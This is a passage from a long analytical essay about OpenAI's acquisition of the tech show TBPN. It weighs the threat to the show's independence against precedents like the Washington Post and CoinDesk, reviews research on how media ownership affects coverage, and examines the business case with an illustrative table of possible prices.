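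TBPN had become prominent by attracting executives from across the industry. On the day of the sale, Axios said it was unclear whether the show could still get interviews with OpenAI's competitors. The show might come to resemble ordinary owned media (channels that a company controls), with guests drawn from OpenAI's current and potential partners and investors.

Rivals had reasons to stay away. One was that an appearance by a well-known Google executive would add to the value of an OpenAI property. Another was the risk to confidential plans. Companies had trusted Coogan and Hays with unannounced news by offering them exclusives, which TheWrap reported the hosts sent on to newspapers. After the sale, a competitor that did this would be sharing its news with two OpenAI employees who also advised on OpenAI's marketing. The covenant restrains OpenAI but cannot oblige Google to accept an invitation.

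Executives go where their audience is. Anthropic and Google want to recruit the engineers who watch TBPN and sell to the founders who watch it, and staying away would leave those viewers to OpenAI. Most of the industry still posts on X even though its owner, Elon Musk, also owns an AI company. A complete boycott of TBPN therefore always seemed less likely than a gradual change in who appeared on the show. Chief executives might send a product manager, or appear for a big launch and skip the casual conversations. Startup founders hoping to sell to OpenAI, or to be bought by it, would have more reason to appear than those competing with it.

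Futrelle saw another danger in giving up neutrality, which was that Musk might reduce TBPN's reach on X, where it found most of its viewers. Musk was suing Altman and others at OpenAI for $134 billion, and he was widely reported to have used X's algorithm to limit the reach of outlets and people he disliked. He had no obvious reason to do this to TBPN while neither side of the dispute owned it.

Viewers might also stop believing that the hosts' enthusiasm was sincere. Spiers's distinction matters because people forgive a fan more readily than a salesman, even if both say the same thing. Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, told Pigman, in *Wary of news media, Silicon Valley builds its own*, that the show would lose credibility under OpenAI and that people would take everything it said as marketing. The second claim is probably too broad, since praise for an accounting startup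 has little to do with OpenAI. But if Coogan calls a new ChatGPT feature brilliant or a new version of Claude unimpressive, viewers can no longer tell whether he would have said the same if OpenAI didn't own the show.

Hunt took the opposite view in Fortune. "The audience doesn't care who signs the checks," he wrote, so long as the people they trust still offer something worth their time. He may be right about viewers who come for the jokes and the gong. But he assumes that the other viewers will still trust those people after the sale, which was the point in dispute.

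In "TBPN's Lovable Underdog Era Ends", Abram Brown of The Information argued that the hosts' charm had worked because they were outsiders who made traditional media look foolish and won access to people who would never speak as readily to a reporter from a large company. He thought it would be less endearing when they worked for a corporate giant, at a time when the public was wary of AI and of OpenAI in particular. He put the odds of OpenAI destroying the show at "not, uh, zero", though he enjoyed it and hoped it would survive.

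Mowshowitz was more certain and headed this part of his post "RIP TBPN", although he quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford's remark that the show had never been particularly critical. He also reproduced a list of the contract's terms, which go further than Simo's memo by barring OpenAI from materially altering, discontinuing or rebranding the show. He granted that the contract "says the right things" but did not believe in it. He thought that buying the show had already revealed what OpenAI wanted, and that an outlet reporting to Lehane was doomed from the start, even if Altman sincerely hoped the hosts would not go easier on him. He thought the show might still be entertaining and useful, as well-made state media can be.

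Mowshowitz wrote that he had turned down an investment in Anthropic, which he considered an obviously excellent one, to avoid both bias and the appearance of it. By that standard, TBPN lost some independence when it was sold, regardless of what it broadcast afterward. Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, thought that buying an "independent-ish" outlet the buyer already likes can only hurt the outlet's credibility, which raises the question of why a company would pay for goodwill it already had. Redford would presumably answer that TBPN had no credibility to hurt. That may be true among the general public, but TBPN's viewers had been treating it as a common meeting place for the industry.

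### What evidence would show a loss

Soft interviews with OpenAI's executives after April would prove very little, because they were already soft before then. Anyone looking for a change has to compare TBPN's later episodes with its earlier ones, which is possible, though slow, because the show puts full episodes online.

The guest list is the easiest thing to check. One could count the senior people from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI who appeared in the six months before the sale and the six months after, and note their rank. A drop from six Anthropic appearances to one, for example, would point to a loss of independence if the same people were still giving interviews to other podcasts, but would mean much less if Anthropic had cut back on interviews everywhere. Whether OpenAI's critics appear also matters. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill, suggested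 on X that the hosts could invite him on to prove their independence from Lehane.

Equal treatment would be harder to measure. The fairest method would be to pair similar events, such as a botched launch at OpenAI and one at Google, and compare how long the hosts spent on each, whether they asked follow-up questions, and which segments became clips. Coogan already had a long friendship with Altman in 2025, so a gap in OpenAI's favour would have to be wider than it was that year to suggest that the purchase had an effect.

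Trust is the hardest to measure. Audience figures are a poor guide to it because people might keep watching TBPN to find out what OpenAI wanted the industry to think. A survey of regular viewers would be better, especially if it asked whether they still relied on the hosts' opinions of products from OpenAI and its competitors.

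## How the purchase compares with other owners and funders of news

In the first weeks of April, nobody could yet compare TBPN's episodes before and after the sale, so commentators argued from earlier examples of companies backing media. Lehane cited Westinghouse Electric's ownership of CBS and Microsoft's partnership with NBC to launch the news channel MSNBC. CNN's media newsletter cited RCA's creation of NBC in 1926, partly to sell radios. Gruber, on Daring Fireball, compared the purchase to that of the Washington Post.

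Other outlets are useful comparisons for TBPN mainly if they regularly cover their owners. An owner who is seldom covered has few occasions to interfere. It also matters whether the owner is a company or a wealthy individual. A company has products to sell and employs people to look after its reputation, while an individual may be thinking of their politics or other businesses.

### Owners who seldom appear in the coverage

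Many of the friendlier precedents involve outlets that had little reason to discuss their owners. RCA needed people to want a radio, so any popular programme served its purpose. In the 1950s General Electric sponsored *General Electric Theater*, a drama series presented by Ronald Reagan that did not report on the company. MSNBC did report news, but its co-owner Microsoft was one subject among hundreds. Penn Entertainment, a casino company, bought Barstool Sports, which covered sport, and later sold it back to its founder. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce personally owns *Time*, which can go for weeks without mentioning his firm.

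Brett Dashevsky, the founder of Creator Economy NYC, told his followers that OpenAI bought TBPN for the same reason HubSpot bought The Hustle, a business newsletter, which was to get direct access to a valuable audience. He may be right about the motive, but The Hustle can easily avoid writing about a maker of marketing software, whereas TBPN could hardly go a day in 2026 without discussing OpenAI. This difference limits how far Hunt could generalise from his work at HubSpot when he wrote that audiences don't care who owns what they watch.

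Two financial companies are closer comparisons to OpenAI. Plaid, which connects banks with financial apps, bought the newsletter This Week in Fintech in March 2026, Axios reported, so it now owns a publication about its customers and competitors. That purchase came only weeks before OpenAI's, too recently for Plaid to have a track record as an owner. The brokerage Robinhood bought the newsletter MarketSnacks in 2019 and launched a news outlet, Sherwood, in 2023. Sherwood News covers the markets where Robinhood's customers trade and prints a notice that Robinhood owns it.

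Historian Margaret O'Mara, interviewed by NPR, placed the TBPN deal among the media channels that technology companies and investors have launched for themselves. "These are vehicles that are advancing the goals of their owners and sponsors," she said in the report, which Michigan Public republished. Her example, a website called Future, did not last long. She thought OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among technology insiders, and that it had bought a niche publication partly because it liked the show and could afford to.

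### Future

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Future in June 2021. Margit Wennmachers, the partner in charge of marketing, was open about its purpose. Pixel Envy's *Andreessen Horowitz Stops Producing Marketing Gunge at Future.com* quotes her as saying, "We want to write about stuff we know and that we invest in." Werd I/O's *Andreessen Horowitz’s ‘Future’ is a media machine* reproduces another remark, in which she said the firm was in the business of providing returns to its investors and that she wanted to advance "the narrative of the pro case for the future".

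The firm hired an experienced journalist, Maggie Leung, to edit the site. Her colleague Sonal Chokshi told the Columbia Journalism Review that she hated hearing that Future would be "relentlessly positive" about the firm's investments. She said the site would not run "some essay by some rich guy without interrogating it".

Eric Newcomer, whose reporting had helped start the uproar over Andreessen Horowitz's media plans, came to think the backlash was overblown. In *Andreessen Horowitz and the 'Future' of Media*, he described the firm's site, Future, as a collection of essays that did not compete with reporters, and said that anyone who read nothing else would miss most of what was happening in technology. He worried more about the firm's refusal to cooperate with the press, which Future made easier. He also quoted the columnist Matt Yglesias, who thought the site was ineffective propaganda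 because its purpose was so obvious that even readers who shared its optimism would be on guard against being duped.

Future published its last story on 5 October 2022. *Andreessen Horowitz shuts tech pub Future* (Roush, 2022), which summarises an Insider investigation, reports that estimated visits fell from about 1.3 million in July to 423,000 in September. Most of the editorial staff left. The figures do not show why visits fell, and the site may also have been publishing less by then.

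Future's failure somewhat supports Simo's decision to buy a show instead of building one. Andreessen Horowitz had money, contacts and professional editors, but it never gave readers a reason to come back every day, whereas TBPN already had daily viewers. Future has little bearing on OpenAI's promise of independence, however, because Andreessen Horowitz never claimed to leave its editors alone. Yglesias's criticism is more worrying for OpenAI, because a sympathetic engineer who used to enjoy TBPN might now watch it for signs of a sales pitch.

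### The Washington Post

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought The Washington Post in 2013 for $250 million. He reportedly took a fairly hands-off approach in his first ten years as owner, according to The Nation (2026). In 2018 he told the head of the publisher Axel Springer that he would be "humiliated to interfere" with coverage and would turn bright red, according to Common Dreams.

Days before the November 2024 presidential election, Bezos cancelled The Washington Post's endorsement of Kamala Harris. More than 250,000 subscribers cancelled within days, Nieman Lab (2025) reported. In February 2025 he announced that the opinion section would write in support of "personal liberties and free markets" and would not publish opposing views. The section's editor, David Shipley, argued against the change and then resigned, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In March the columnist Ruth Marcus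 quit after 40 years at the paper because the publisher would not run her column criticising Bezos, according to Poynter.

Sally McMillan, a former journalist and professor, applied this history to TBPN in Post Alley's *OpenAI Buys a Media Company* (2026). She answered OpenAI's promise of independence with "History suggests otherwise." One of her examples was the cartoonist Ann Telnaes, who resigned in January 2025 after The Washington Post refused a drawing of Bezos and other billionaires laying bags of cash before a statue of Donald Trump. McMillan took the refusal as Bezos exercising editorial control, but she cited no order from him. An editor may have rejected the cartoon without one, out of the kind of caution that TBPN's critics expected from its hosts.

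These incidents all concern opinion pages, where Nieman Lab conceded that owners have traditionally had the right to set the line. They do not show that Bezos told reporters what to write. But Coogan and Hays mostly give opinions, so the opinion pages are the relevant comparison for TBPN. The Post also cut its newsroom in February 2026, when it laid off a third of its staff and closed its sports section and several foreign bureaus (Bauder 2026, *Jeff Bezos’ mass layoffs at the Washington Post*). An owner can make such cuts for purely financial reasons, but they still reduce what the paper can cover.

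The Post's loss of subscribers casts doubt on Lehane's argument that OpenAI would protect TBPN's credibility because it had paid for it. Bezos had paid for the Post's credibility too, yet he lost a quarter of a million subscribers over one decision and went further in the same direction four months later. An owner can rationally accept such losses if his other interests are much larger, and Bezos's Amazon and his rocket company, Blue Origin, both depend on decisions in Washington. OpenAI's other interests are even larger relative to TBPN. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so even at a price of $300 million, TBPN would be worth less than 0.05 per cent of its owner's value.

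The comparison with Bezos is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. OpenAI wrote its commitment into a contract with the sellers, while Bezos said he would be embarrassed to interfere, a feeling that could change.

### CoinDesk

CoinDesk, a news site about cryptocurrency, is the closest precedent, because its owner, Digital Currency Group, was in the industry the site covered and had publicly promised not to interfere with it. CoinDesk became known for exposing the fraud at the exchange FTX in 2022. The crash that followed damaged Digital Currency Group, which sold the site to another exchange, Bullish, for about $75 million in late 2023.

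Bullish promised that CoinDesk would be an independent subsidiary. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the new chief executive, Sara Stratoberdha, was committed to its "journalistic independence and integrity". Bullish also appointed Matt Murray, a former editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, to chair an editorial committee. He was its only member, and in June 2024 he also became executive editor of the Washington Post.

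That November Callan Quinn, a CoinDesk reporter, covered an event at which the crypto billionaire Justin Sun ate a banana that was part of an artwork he had bought for $6.2 million. Her article was sceptical and mentioned the fraud charges that American regulators had brought against him, which he was contesting. Sun's company, Tron, was a major sponsor of CoinDesk's conferences. His team complained about the article's tone, and Bullish ordered the editors to take it down, according to the people who spoke to Schwartz for *Billionaire Justin Sun allegedly pushed CoinDesk’s new owners to remove banana article* (2024). The editors removed it without the usual retraction notice. Quinn told Columbia Journalism Review that she learned of the removal when one of them rang to apologise (*The Lessons of Crypto Media*, 2025).

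The staff asked Bullish to restore the article with an editor's note, but the company refused. Murray resigned from the committee in mid-December. Four days later Bullish dismissed the editor-in-chief and both his deputies, one of whom also oversaw ethics and standards (Schwartz, 2024, *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy*). Stratoberdha told employees that the dismissals were meant to cut costs and repeated the company's commitment to independence. She also said that the layoff was planned and was not a response to the article or to the staff's defence of it. That could be true, but outsiders cannot check it. The remaining staff wrote in a letter quoted by Talking Biz News that the committee had been "all for show".

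The article was not about Bullish, but being a customer of one of its subsidiaries gave Sun enough influence. OpenAI's plan to close TBPN's advertising business removes this route for pressure, but any of OpenAI's own investors, suppliers or large customers could still call someone senior to complain about a segment.

Murray could not get the article restored, but his resignation helped bring the dispute to public attention. In the terms they have described, OpenAI and TBPN name nobody who could draw attention to a dispute in this way. TBPN also has no newsroom of reporters who could write protest letters and talk to Fortune. If the show skipped a subject, there would be no deleted page to serve as evidence.

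CoinDesk's previous owner, Digital Currency Group, was also a company with large interests in the crypto industry, but it tolerated reporting on FTX that contributed to its own financial troubles, as well as some unflattering coverage of itself. CoinDesk did its best work under that owner, so the example of Bullish doesn't show that corporate owners always interfere.

### What studies of ownership have found

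Individual cases can be chosen to suit an argument, so it helps to look at research that compares many outlets. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) examined how newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996's loosening of limits on how many television stations a company could own. Newspapers whose owners stood to gain from the change covered it substantially differently from those whose owners did not, and the differences followed the owners' interests.

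The same law gave existing broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. Snider and Page concluded in their working paper, *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, that owners' economic interests had also affected coverage of this provision. They advised caution in generalising because the owners had so much at stake. Neither study can entirely rule out that companies with television interests ran different sorts of newspapers to begin with.

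A purchase allows a better test, since researchers can compare the same outlet before and after. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, did this for local television stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conglomerate, bought in 2017. They analysed more than 7 million segments from over 700 stations and compared the changes at Sinclair's new stations with those at other stations in the same markets. The comparison matters because a busy year in Washington would have increased political coverage everywhere. After the purchase, coverage at the acquired stations moved to the right, and the share of programming about national politics rose by about three percentage points more than at the other stations. They described the rise as a 25 per cent increase, which implies that the share went from roughly 12 per cent to 15.

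The Sinclair study is good evidence that a new owner can change what an outlet broadcasts within months, but it is weaker evidence about TBPN. Sinclair runs a chain of stations and saves money by sending one national segment to many of them, which may explain part of the shift. The study also measured political coverage in general and did not test whether stations began to cover Sinclair more favorably.

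Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?*, found much less influence from owners. They measured how closely the language of American daily newspapers resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Newspapers mostly leaned the way their readers did, and readers' preferences accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation between papers. The identity of the owner explained far less.

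These results are compatible, because a newspaper owner who wants to sell papers has good reason to give readers the politics they like and to interfere only where his own money is at stake, as it was in 1996. By that logic, TBPN's general outlook would change little, and the risk of interference would be greater in segments about OpenAI. Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding also depends on papers needing their readers' money. TBPN was about to give up its advertising, so it would have less reason than a newspaper to follow its audience.

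### The commentators' own interests

Many of the outlets that judged the purchase had financial ties to OpenAI. The owners of the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and the New Yorker agreed in 2024 to license articles to OpenAI, and Axios accepted its money in 2025 to expand local coverage. The New York Times and The Intercept were suing OpenAI for using their articles without permission.

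The outlets' ties to OpenAI are a poor guide to what they published. The New Yorker ran its long and damaging article about Altman while its owner had a licensing agreement with OpenAI. CNN quoted journalists from both of the outlets that were suing the company. Mike Isaac of the New York Times called the purchase "a marketing expense", which is not necessarily a criticism. Sam Biddle of The Intercept was much harsher, saying that one of the few growth areas left in media was "telling tech executives what they want to hear".

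The Information competes directly with TBPN. Its *TITV Daily Show* airs live every weekday at 10 a.m. Pacific time, an hour before TBPN starts, and also appears on X and YouTube. Its slogan describes the show as news from the people who break the story and adds, "The rest is just commentary." The Information would gain if executives stopped seeing TBPN as neutral. Yet Peers, who writes for The Information, saw nothing wrong with a friendly show for technology people, and his colleague Brown hoped TBPN would survive. Jessica Lessin, who owns The Information, was more pointed, saying that Elon Musk "has X" and now Altman "has TBPN".

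The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that pays for early-career reporters to work in other newsrooms. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also supports work on those dangers. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained to NBC News in late 2025 about a story on the company's legal threats against nonprofit critics. OpenAI did not dispute the reporting itself, but Tarbell had paid the story's author, and the Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

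Tarbell has also placed fellows at *Time*, Bloomberg, The Verge and The Information. Semafor, which published Tani's article, briefly had one but ended the arrangement without running any of the fellow's work. Tarbell says a strict firewall separates its funding from what fellows write, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani their editors direct the fellows. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on AI.

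Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose briefing had questioned whether TBPN could be independent while reporting to Lehane. Transformer's readers have to trust a similar promise of independence. If The Decoder is right that whoever pays the salaries can always take independence back, Tarbell could take back Transformer's. Unlike OpenAI, Tarbell does not sell an AI model, and Transformer's staff do not write publicity for the companies they cover. But Transformer covers AI policy, and Tarbell's funders want particular policies.

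None of this makes Transformer wrong about TBPN. Its briefing relied on facts that OpenAI itself had announced, so readers can check them and follow the reasoning without trusting Transformer. Its funding matters more to why it chose to criticise this deal and whether it would examine a purchase by one of its own funders as closely, which readers cannot judge from a single article. The number of critical articles is also weaker evidence than it looks if many of their publishers compete with TBPN or are in court with OpenAI.

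Coogan and Hays deserve the same treatment. If Coogan says on air that a competitor's model costs too much and gives the prices, OpenAI's ownership of the show doesn't affect whether he is right.

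## The business case for the purchase and the doubts about it

TBPN could be worth what OpenAI paid even if it lost its neutrality. Several business writers therefore focused less on the show's independence than on how OpenAI could use it to justify a price in the low hundreds of millions.

Shontell gave three reasons in Fortune why the deal was not "totally crazy". OpenAI gained a large marketing outlet after more than a year of trouble with its public image. It may also have wanted Coogan and Hays because they could fill a gap in its communications staff. And live video may hold its value as AI improves, because viewers will find it harder to tell whether a recording is real. On whether the purchase was smart, she wrote "For TBPN, absolutely", but gave no verdict for OpenAI. She compared the sale to AOL's $315 million purchase of the Huffington Post, which she said persuaded investors to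 take digital media seriously. That comparison concerns the effect of the price on other media founders and doesn't address whether AOL got its money's worth.

Martin Peers was also partly persuaded. Writing in The Information just after OpenAI closed Sora, its AI video generator, he said the company now wanted to use videos to get people to adopt AI.

### Going direct

Much of the case for the deal is based on what technology companies call going direct, or announcing and explaining themselves through their own channels instead of through reporters. A founder with a new product might post a thread and a launch video, then talk about it on a friendly podcast. The company chooses the timing and wording and avoids most of the awkward questions, but it loses the credibility of having an outsider check the story. TheWrap attributed the trend partly to entrepreneurs' and venture capital firms'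 frustration with how the press covered them. Companies outside technology do it too, and Michigan Public mentioned podcasts from JPMorganChase and the grocery chain Trader Joe's.

In Newcomer Pod's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI* (2026), a July interview with Eric Newcomer, Coogan said he advises founders to do everything: CNBC, a Wall Street Journal exclusive, a magazine profile, and their own posts. He said few founders are in a position to turn the New York Times away. A startup with no following reaches almost nobody through its own channels, which is one reason so many wanted to be on TBPN.

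OpenAI gets plenty of attention, but many people who hear its announcements distrust them, and more channels of its own would not fix that. M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, thought Simo recognised this. In *OpenAI's Soft Power Play*, he read her memo as a decision to buy a media outlet after considering whether to build one. He called the aim soft power, meaning influence through attraction. TBPN's hosts already covered AI more positively than most outlets did, so OpenAI could leave them alone and still benefit from what they said. This is probably the most coherent defence of the purchase, because it doesn't require OpenAI to break its promise of independence.

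### Why a small audience might be worth a lot

Kara Swisher, a technology journalist and podcaster, and Neil Cybart, an analyst best known for writing about Apple, questioned the deal because so few people watched the show, Faris reports in *Here's what smart people are saying about OpenAI's head-turning TBPN acquisition*. Defenders of the deal replied that it matters who watches.

A show that reaches a few thousand executives and investors could be worth more to a software company than a general programme with millions of viewers. In an example with invented prices, a subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. An executive who chooses a coding tool for 2,000 engineers, at $500 each, brings in $1 million, as much as about 4,200 subscribers. Investors can also recommend a product to every company they fund.

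Hunt made this argument in more detail. He wrote that OpenAI had bought influence "already packaged with distribution", by which he meant hosts who know how to shape a story, viewers who trust them, and a channel that reaches those viewers every day. He cited the research firm Gartner's estimate that a business purchase now involves six to ten people and nearly thirty contacts with the seller. A daily show can supply many of those contacts before a salesperson calls.

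Hunt's evidence came from his employer, HubSpot, which bought The Hustle and the podcast My First Million, and later the publications Mindstream and Starter Story. He said the audience still trusted the outlets after HubSpot bought them, and that HubSpot makes money from them by turning readers into sales prospects instead of selling advertising. *OpenAI bought a media company. Here's what that actually signals*, in Shira's Newsletter, made the same comparison, saying that The Hustle reached startup founders and investors whom HubSpot wanted, and that its subscribers had cost less than $2 each.

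Hunt, who runs these outlets, gave no sales figures to support his argument, but he openly acknowledged the main weakness in OpenAI's case. "Strategy without a business model is just a thesis," he wrote, and he did not know how OpenAI would make money from such a small audience. He thought the usual method, advertising and branded content, would make it hard for the show to stay independent.

Simon Owens, who writes a newsletter about the media industry, rejected the HubSpot comparison in *The OpenAI acquisition of TBPN was really dumb*. He said HubSpot sells software to the small-business leaders who read The Hustle, whereas OpenAI needs more than a billion customers to justify its valuation. He is right about ChatGPT subscriptions. If everyone in TBPN's average audience of 70,000 bought a $20 monthly subscription, the subscriptions would bring in under $17 million a year, and many viewers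 must have been paying already.

He did not consider OpenAI's business customers. Coogan told Newcomer that the hosts' marketing work was by then mostly for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and for sales to large companies. The HubSpot comparison fits those products much better, though TBPN's viewers follow AI closely and may choose their tools long before a host mentions them.

Trust is also unlikely to transfer as easily as Hunt said it did at HubSpot. Working Theorys' *The Season Finale of TBPN* argued that insiders, who made the show valuable, are also the viewers most sensitive to a change of owner. Its writer was "a bit less excited" to watch than a few weeks earlier and guessed that many others in the industry felt the same. Unlike most readers of The Hustle, many of TBPN's viewers compete with OpenAI, invest in its rivals or are deciding whether to buy from it.

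### Paying for the people

Shontell also raised the possibility that the purchase was an acquihire, in which OpenAI wanted Coogan, Hays and their colleagues more than the programme. Simo's plan to use their talent outside the show supports this. At $200 million, OpenAI would have paid about $18 million for each of TBPN's 11 employees. If nearly all the value lay in the two hosts, it would have paid close to $100 million for each, about what AI laboratories had offered individual researchers the summer before.

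Those researchers would have worked full time on the laboratories' products, while Coogan and Hays are on air until 2 p.m. and then have to prepare the next day's show. Owens called $200 million "a dumb amount to pay for some part-time consultants" who had never marketed a company of OpenAI's size.

Coogan's account of the work partly answers this. He said TBPN's sponsors had signed annual contracts that included advice from the hosts on marketing, podcasts and product launches. Businesses were therefore already paying for the advice, at least in combination with advertising. He said having fewer sponsors gave the hosts more time for OpenAI.

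But this also suggests that OpenAI could have had the advice for much less. If a typical sponsor paid about $2 million a year, $200 million would have covered 100 years of sponsorship. The comparison is rough, because a sponsor shared the hosts with other sponsors and would not have told the hosts about unreleased products. OpenAI got far more of the hosts' attention than a sponsor could, but that attention would also need to be worth far more to justify the price.

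Owens also worried that the company would be worthless if the hosts left or something happened to them. Hunt had used nearly the same point to support the deal, writing that the value disappears if anyone separates the talent from the audience and the channel. With deferred payments, the hosts might stay but could still get bored.

### AI's poor public image

Semafor linked the purchase to the industry's reputation. It said the story around AI had turned negative in much of the world outside Silicon Valley, and that OpenAI wanted more influence in changing it. An NBC News poll in March found that most American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Michigan Public reported that Altman had recently said he misjudged how much people distrusted the technology. Shontell added that Americans were much less optimistic about AI than people in China, and some feared this could cause the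 United States to lose its lead.

OpenAI clearly had a problem, but TBPN may not have been able to help with it. The voters in NBC's poll were worried about jobs and data centres, and very few of them watch a three-hour programme about startups. Owens said the show was "preaching to the choir", because its viewers were founders who had already embraced AI.

People in the tech industry may be less united behind AI than Owens assumed. Sara M. Watson, a technology critic, told Michigan Public that people inside AI companies had doubts too. She pointed to staff who had recently quit, including a safety researcher at Anthropic who left to study poetry. If OpenAI wanted to reassure engineers it hoped to hire or keep, TBPN was a sensible place to do it, though that is a much narrower aim than changing what the public thinks of AI.

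Siegler thought soft power would require a bigger show. Seventy thousand viewers was tiny by YouTube's standards, and without growth the hosts would be "talking to the base over and over again". Before the sale they had been free to stay small because their niche paid well. The two main defences of the purchase conflict, because Hunt's depends on a select audience of people who buy software or fund companies, while Semafor's requires millions of ordinary viewers. If Coogan starts explaining basics such as what Nvidia is, he may attract some ordinary viewers but bore the software buyers and investors.

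Short clips might get around this, because they can reach people who would never watch the programme. Cybart noted that TBPN's clips attract more attention than its live broadcasts, but he still expected little from the purchase. In Above Avalon's *Acquiring TBPN Is an OpenAI Hail Mary Pass*, he compared it to the long, desperate throw an American football team tries when time is running out. He wrote that OpenAI was looking for a way to reach consumers and had bought a show so promotional that it had become a caricature.

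Clips also weaken Shontell's point about live video. A viewer watching the broadcast can be fairly sure that Coogan is really speaking, but someone who sees a forty-second clip the next day is watching a recording, which anyone with a good enough video model could fake. Jim Louderback, a writer on online creators whom Owens quoted, had a better reason for thinking the show would last. He expected AI to take over the audience for mainly informational media within two years, but thought viewers would stay loyal to personalities they felt they knew. Even if he is right, he explains only why TBPN is a good business, not why OpenAI should own it.

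### What the price would have to earn

Neither side has disclosed the price, so the calculations in the table below are only illustrative. Newcomer asked Coogan in July whether it was around $200 million, and Coogan said he did not think they would ever comment. The table uses that price and two others within or near the reported range, along with TBPN's 2025 revenue of about $5 million, its projected 2026 revenue of $30 million and an average audience of 70,000.

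| Assumed price | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Multiple of projected 2026 revenue | Price per average viewer | Yearly profit needed for a 10 per cent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20 | 3.3 | $1,430 | $10 million |
| $200 million | 40 | 6.7 | $2,860 | $20 million |
| $300 million | 60 | 10 | $4,290 | $30 million |

The revenue multiple depends more on which year's revenue is used than on which price is assumed. Forty times revenue looks absurd, but 6.7 times is unremarkable for a profitable company that expects to grow sixfold in a year. The price per viewer depends just as much on who is counted. Episodes average 70,000 viewers, but more people than that watch at least sometimes. If Coogan's estimate of 200,000 core viewers is right, a $200 million price comes to $1,000 per core viewer. Counting the show's roughly 345,000 followers on X instead gives about $580 per follower.

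Coogan told Newcomer that the profits "underwrite" the deal. TBPN did not need the money, so the hosts could ask for a high price, but that does not make the price a good one for a buyer that planned to close the advertising business. A multiple of revenue is useful because the buyer normally keeps collecting the revenue. Siegler observed that OpenAI was paying a premium for a business it would then throw out. The multiples became more relevant once TBPN took advertisers back.

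Without advertising, OpenAI would have to earn its return another way. Suppose it paid $200 million and wanted 10 per cent a year, or $20 million. If half of the added business sales were profit, TBPN would have to bring in $40 million a year in sales that OpenAI would not otherwise have made. Each $5 million in annual running costs would add $10 million to that target. If customers paid $1 million a year each, the first $40 million would require 40 customers, or one for every 5,000 people in Coogan's core audience.

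This might be possible, and Coogan said he expected the marketing and enterprise work to provide "complete justification for the deal". But it would be very hard to tell whether that work had justified the purchase. A chief executive who signs up for Codex after watching TBPN has probably also read about it elsewhere, and the company's engineers may have been testing it for months. OpenAI and a sceptic could therefore disagree over whether to credit the show with all of the contract or none of it. A gain in public trust would be even harder to measure in dollars.

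The price was also tiny compared with the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised, so the company could afford a mistake. Owens suspected that Altman had bought "a shiny new plaything" simply because he could. Owens offered no evidence for this, and reporters named Simo as the deal's champion. Om Malik saw the spending as a sign of insecurity. "A confident company doesn't need to blow $150 million on a YouTube show," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Om Malik and Ben Thompson on OpenAI Buying TBPN* (2026).

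### Paying for praise

Even at a much lower price, it would be odd for OpenAI to buy a show whose hosts already liked the company. Newcomer raised this with Coogan in July, saying he understood why the hosts had sold, but if someone is singing your praises, "isn't it better that you don't pay them?"

Coogan replied that this was "the Ben Thompson take" and a good one. Thompson's Stratechery article for subscribers, *OpenAI Buys TBPN, Tech and the Token Tsunami* (2026), was hostile, but the part that Daring Fireball quoted was about OpenAI's strategy as a whole, so Coogan is the only source here for the claim that Thompson made this particular objection.

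Coogan had already described in the same interview how valuable the unpaid praise was. When OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, he said, almost nobody supported it, but he and Hays were delighted because they love advertising. They asked guests from OpenAI how large the business could become, while other interviewers would have asked them to defend the decision. Once OpenAI employed the hosts, viewers could be less sure that they held this unpopular opinion for their own reasons.

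If that doubt leads viewers to give the hosts' favourable remarks about OpenAI half as much weight as before, the show needs roughly twice as many viewers to have the same influence. If they discount the remarks by a quarter, it needs about a third more. Growth on that scale would only restore the benefit OpenAI got for free before the purchase.

Coogan answered that "the value add should outweigh that". He accepted that some people would always ask whether an opinion came from the hosts' relationship with OpenAI. His answer is reasonable in principle, because advice about Codex is still useful when viewers become suspicious. But it means that the off-air work, rather than praise, has to justify the purchase, and Owens's complaint about expensive part-time consultants applies to that work. Coogan gave no figures for it, and he said there were projects he could not discuss.

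OpenAI might also have bought the show to keep it from a competitor, since a TBPN owned by Google or Meta could have been worse for OpenAI than an independent one. None of the deal's defenders emphasized this possibility. Coogan said that he and Hays had not invited rival bids, though OpenAI could still have feared one.

### Whether others would copy it

Hunt expected more deals of this kind. He predicted that the winning technology companies would control how people understand their products and who understands them first. Faris reported that experts saw the purchase as part of a wider move by technology companies into media. Shontell's comparison with the Huffington Post implied that investors would now take personality-led shows more seriously.

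Some companies had moved into media before OpenAI. Coogan left Founders Fund in 2025 to work on TBPN full time. As he recalled, probably on the same day, Erik Torenberg announced that he was joining Andreessen Horowitz and selling the firm his podcast network, Turpentine. Andreessen Horowitz had closed its publication Future less than three years earlier and was now buying an existing outlet, as OpenAI later did.

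More people seem likely to attempt similar sales than to complete them. Owens thought Coogan and Hays would probably never have received a similar offer from anyone else, and few buyers can spend $200 million on a show without needing its advertising revenue. Coogan also doubted that copies of TBPN would work. He said that the show had succeeded by differing from *All-In*, the popular podcast by four technology investors, and that a clone of *All-In* would have done much worse.

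## How the deal was read alongside OpenAI's planned IPO and other acquisitions

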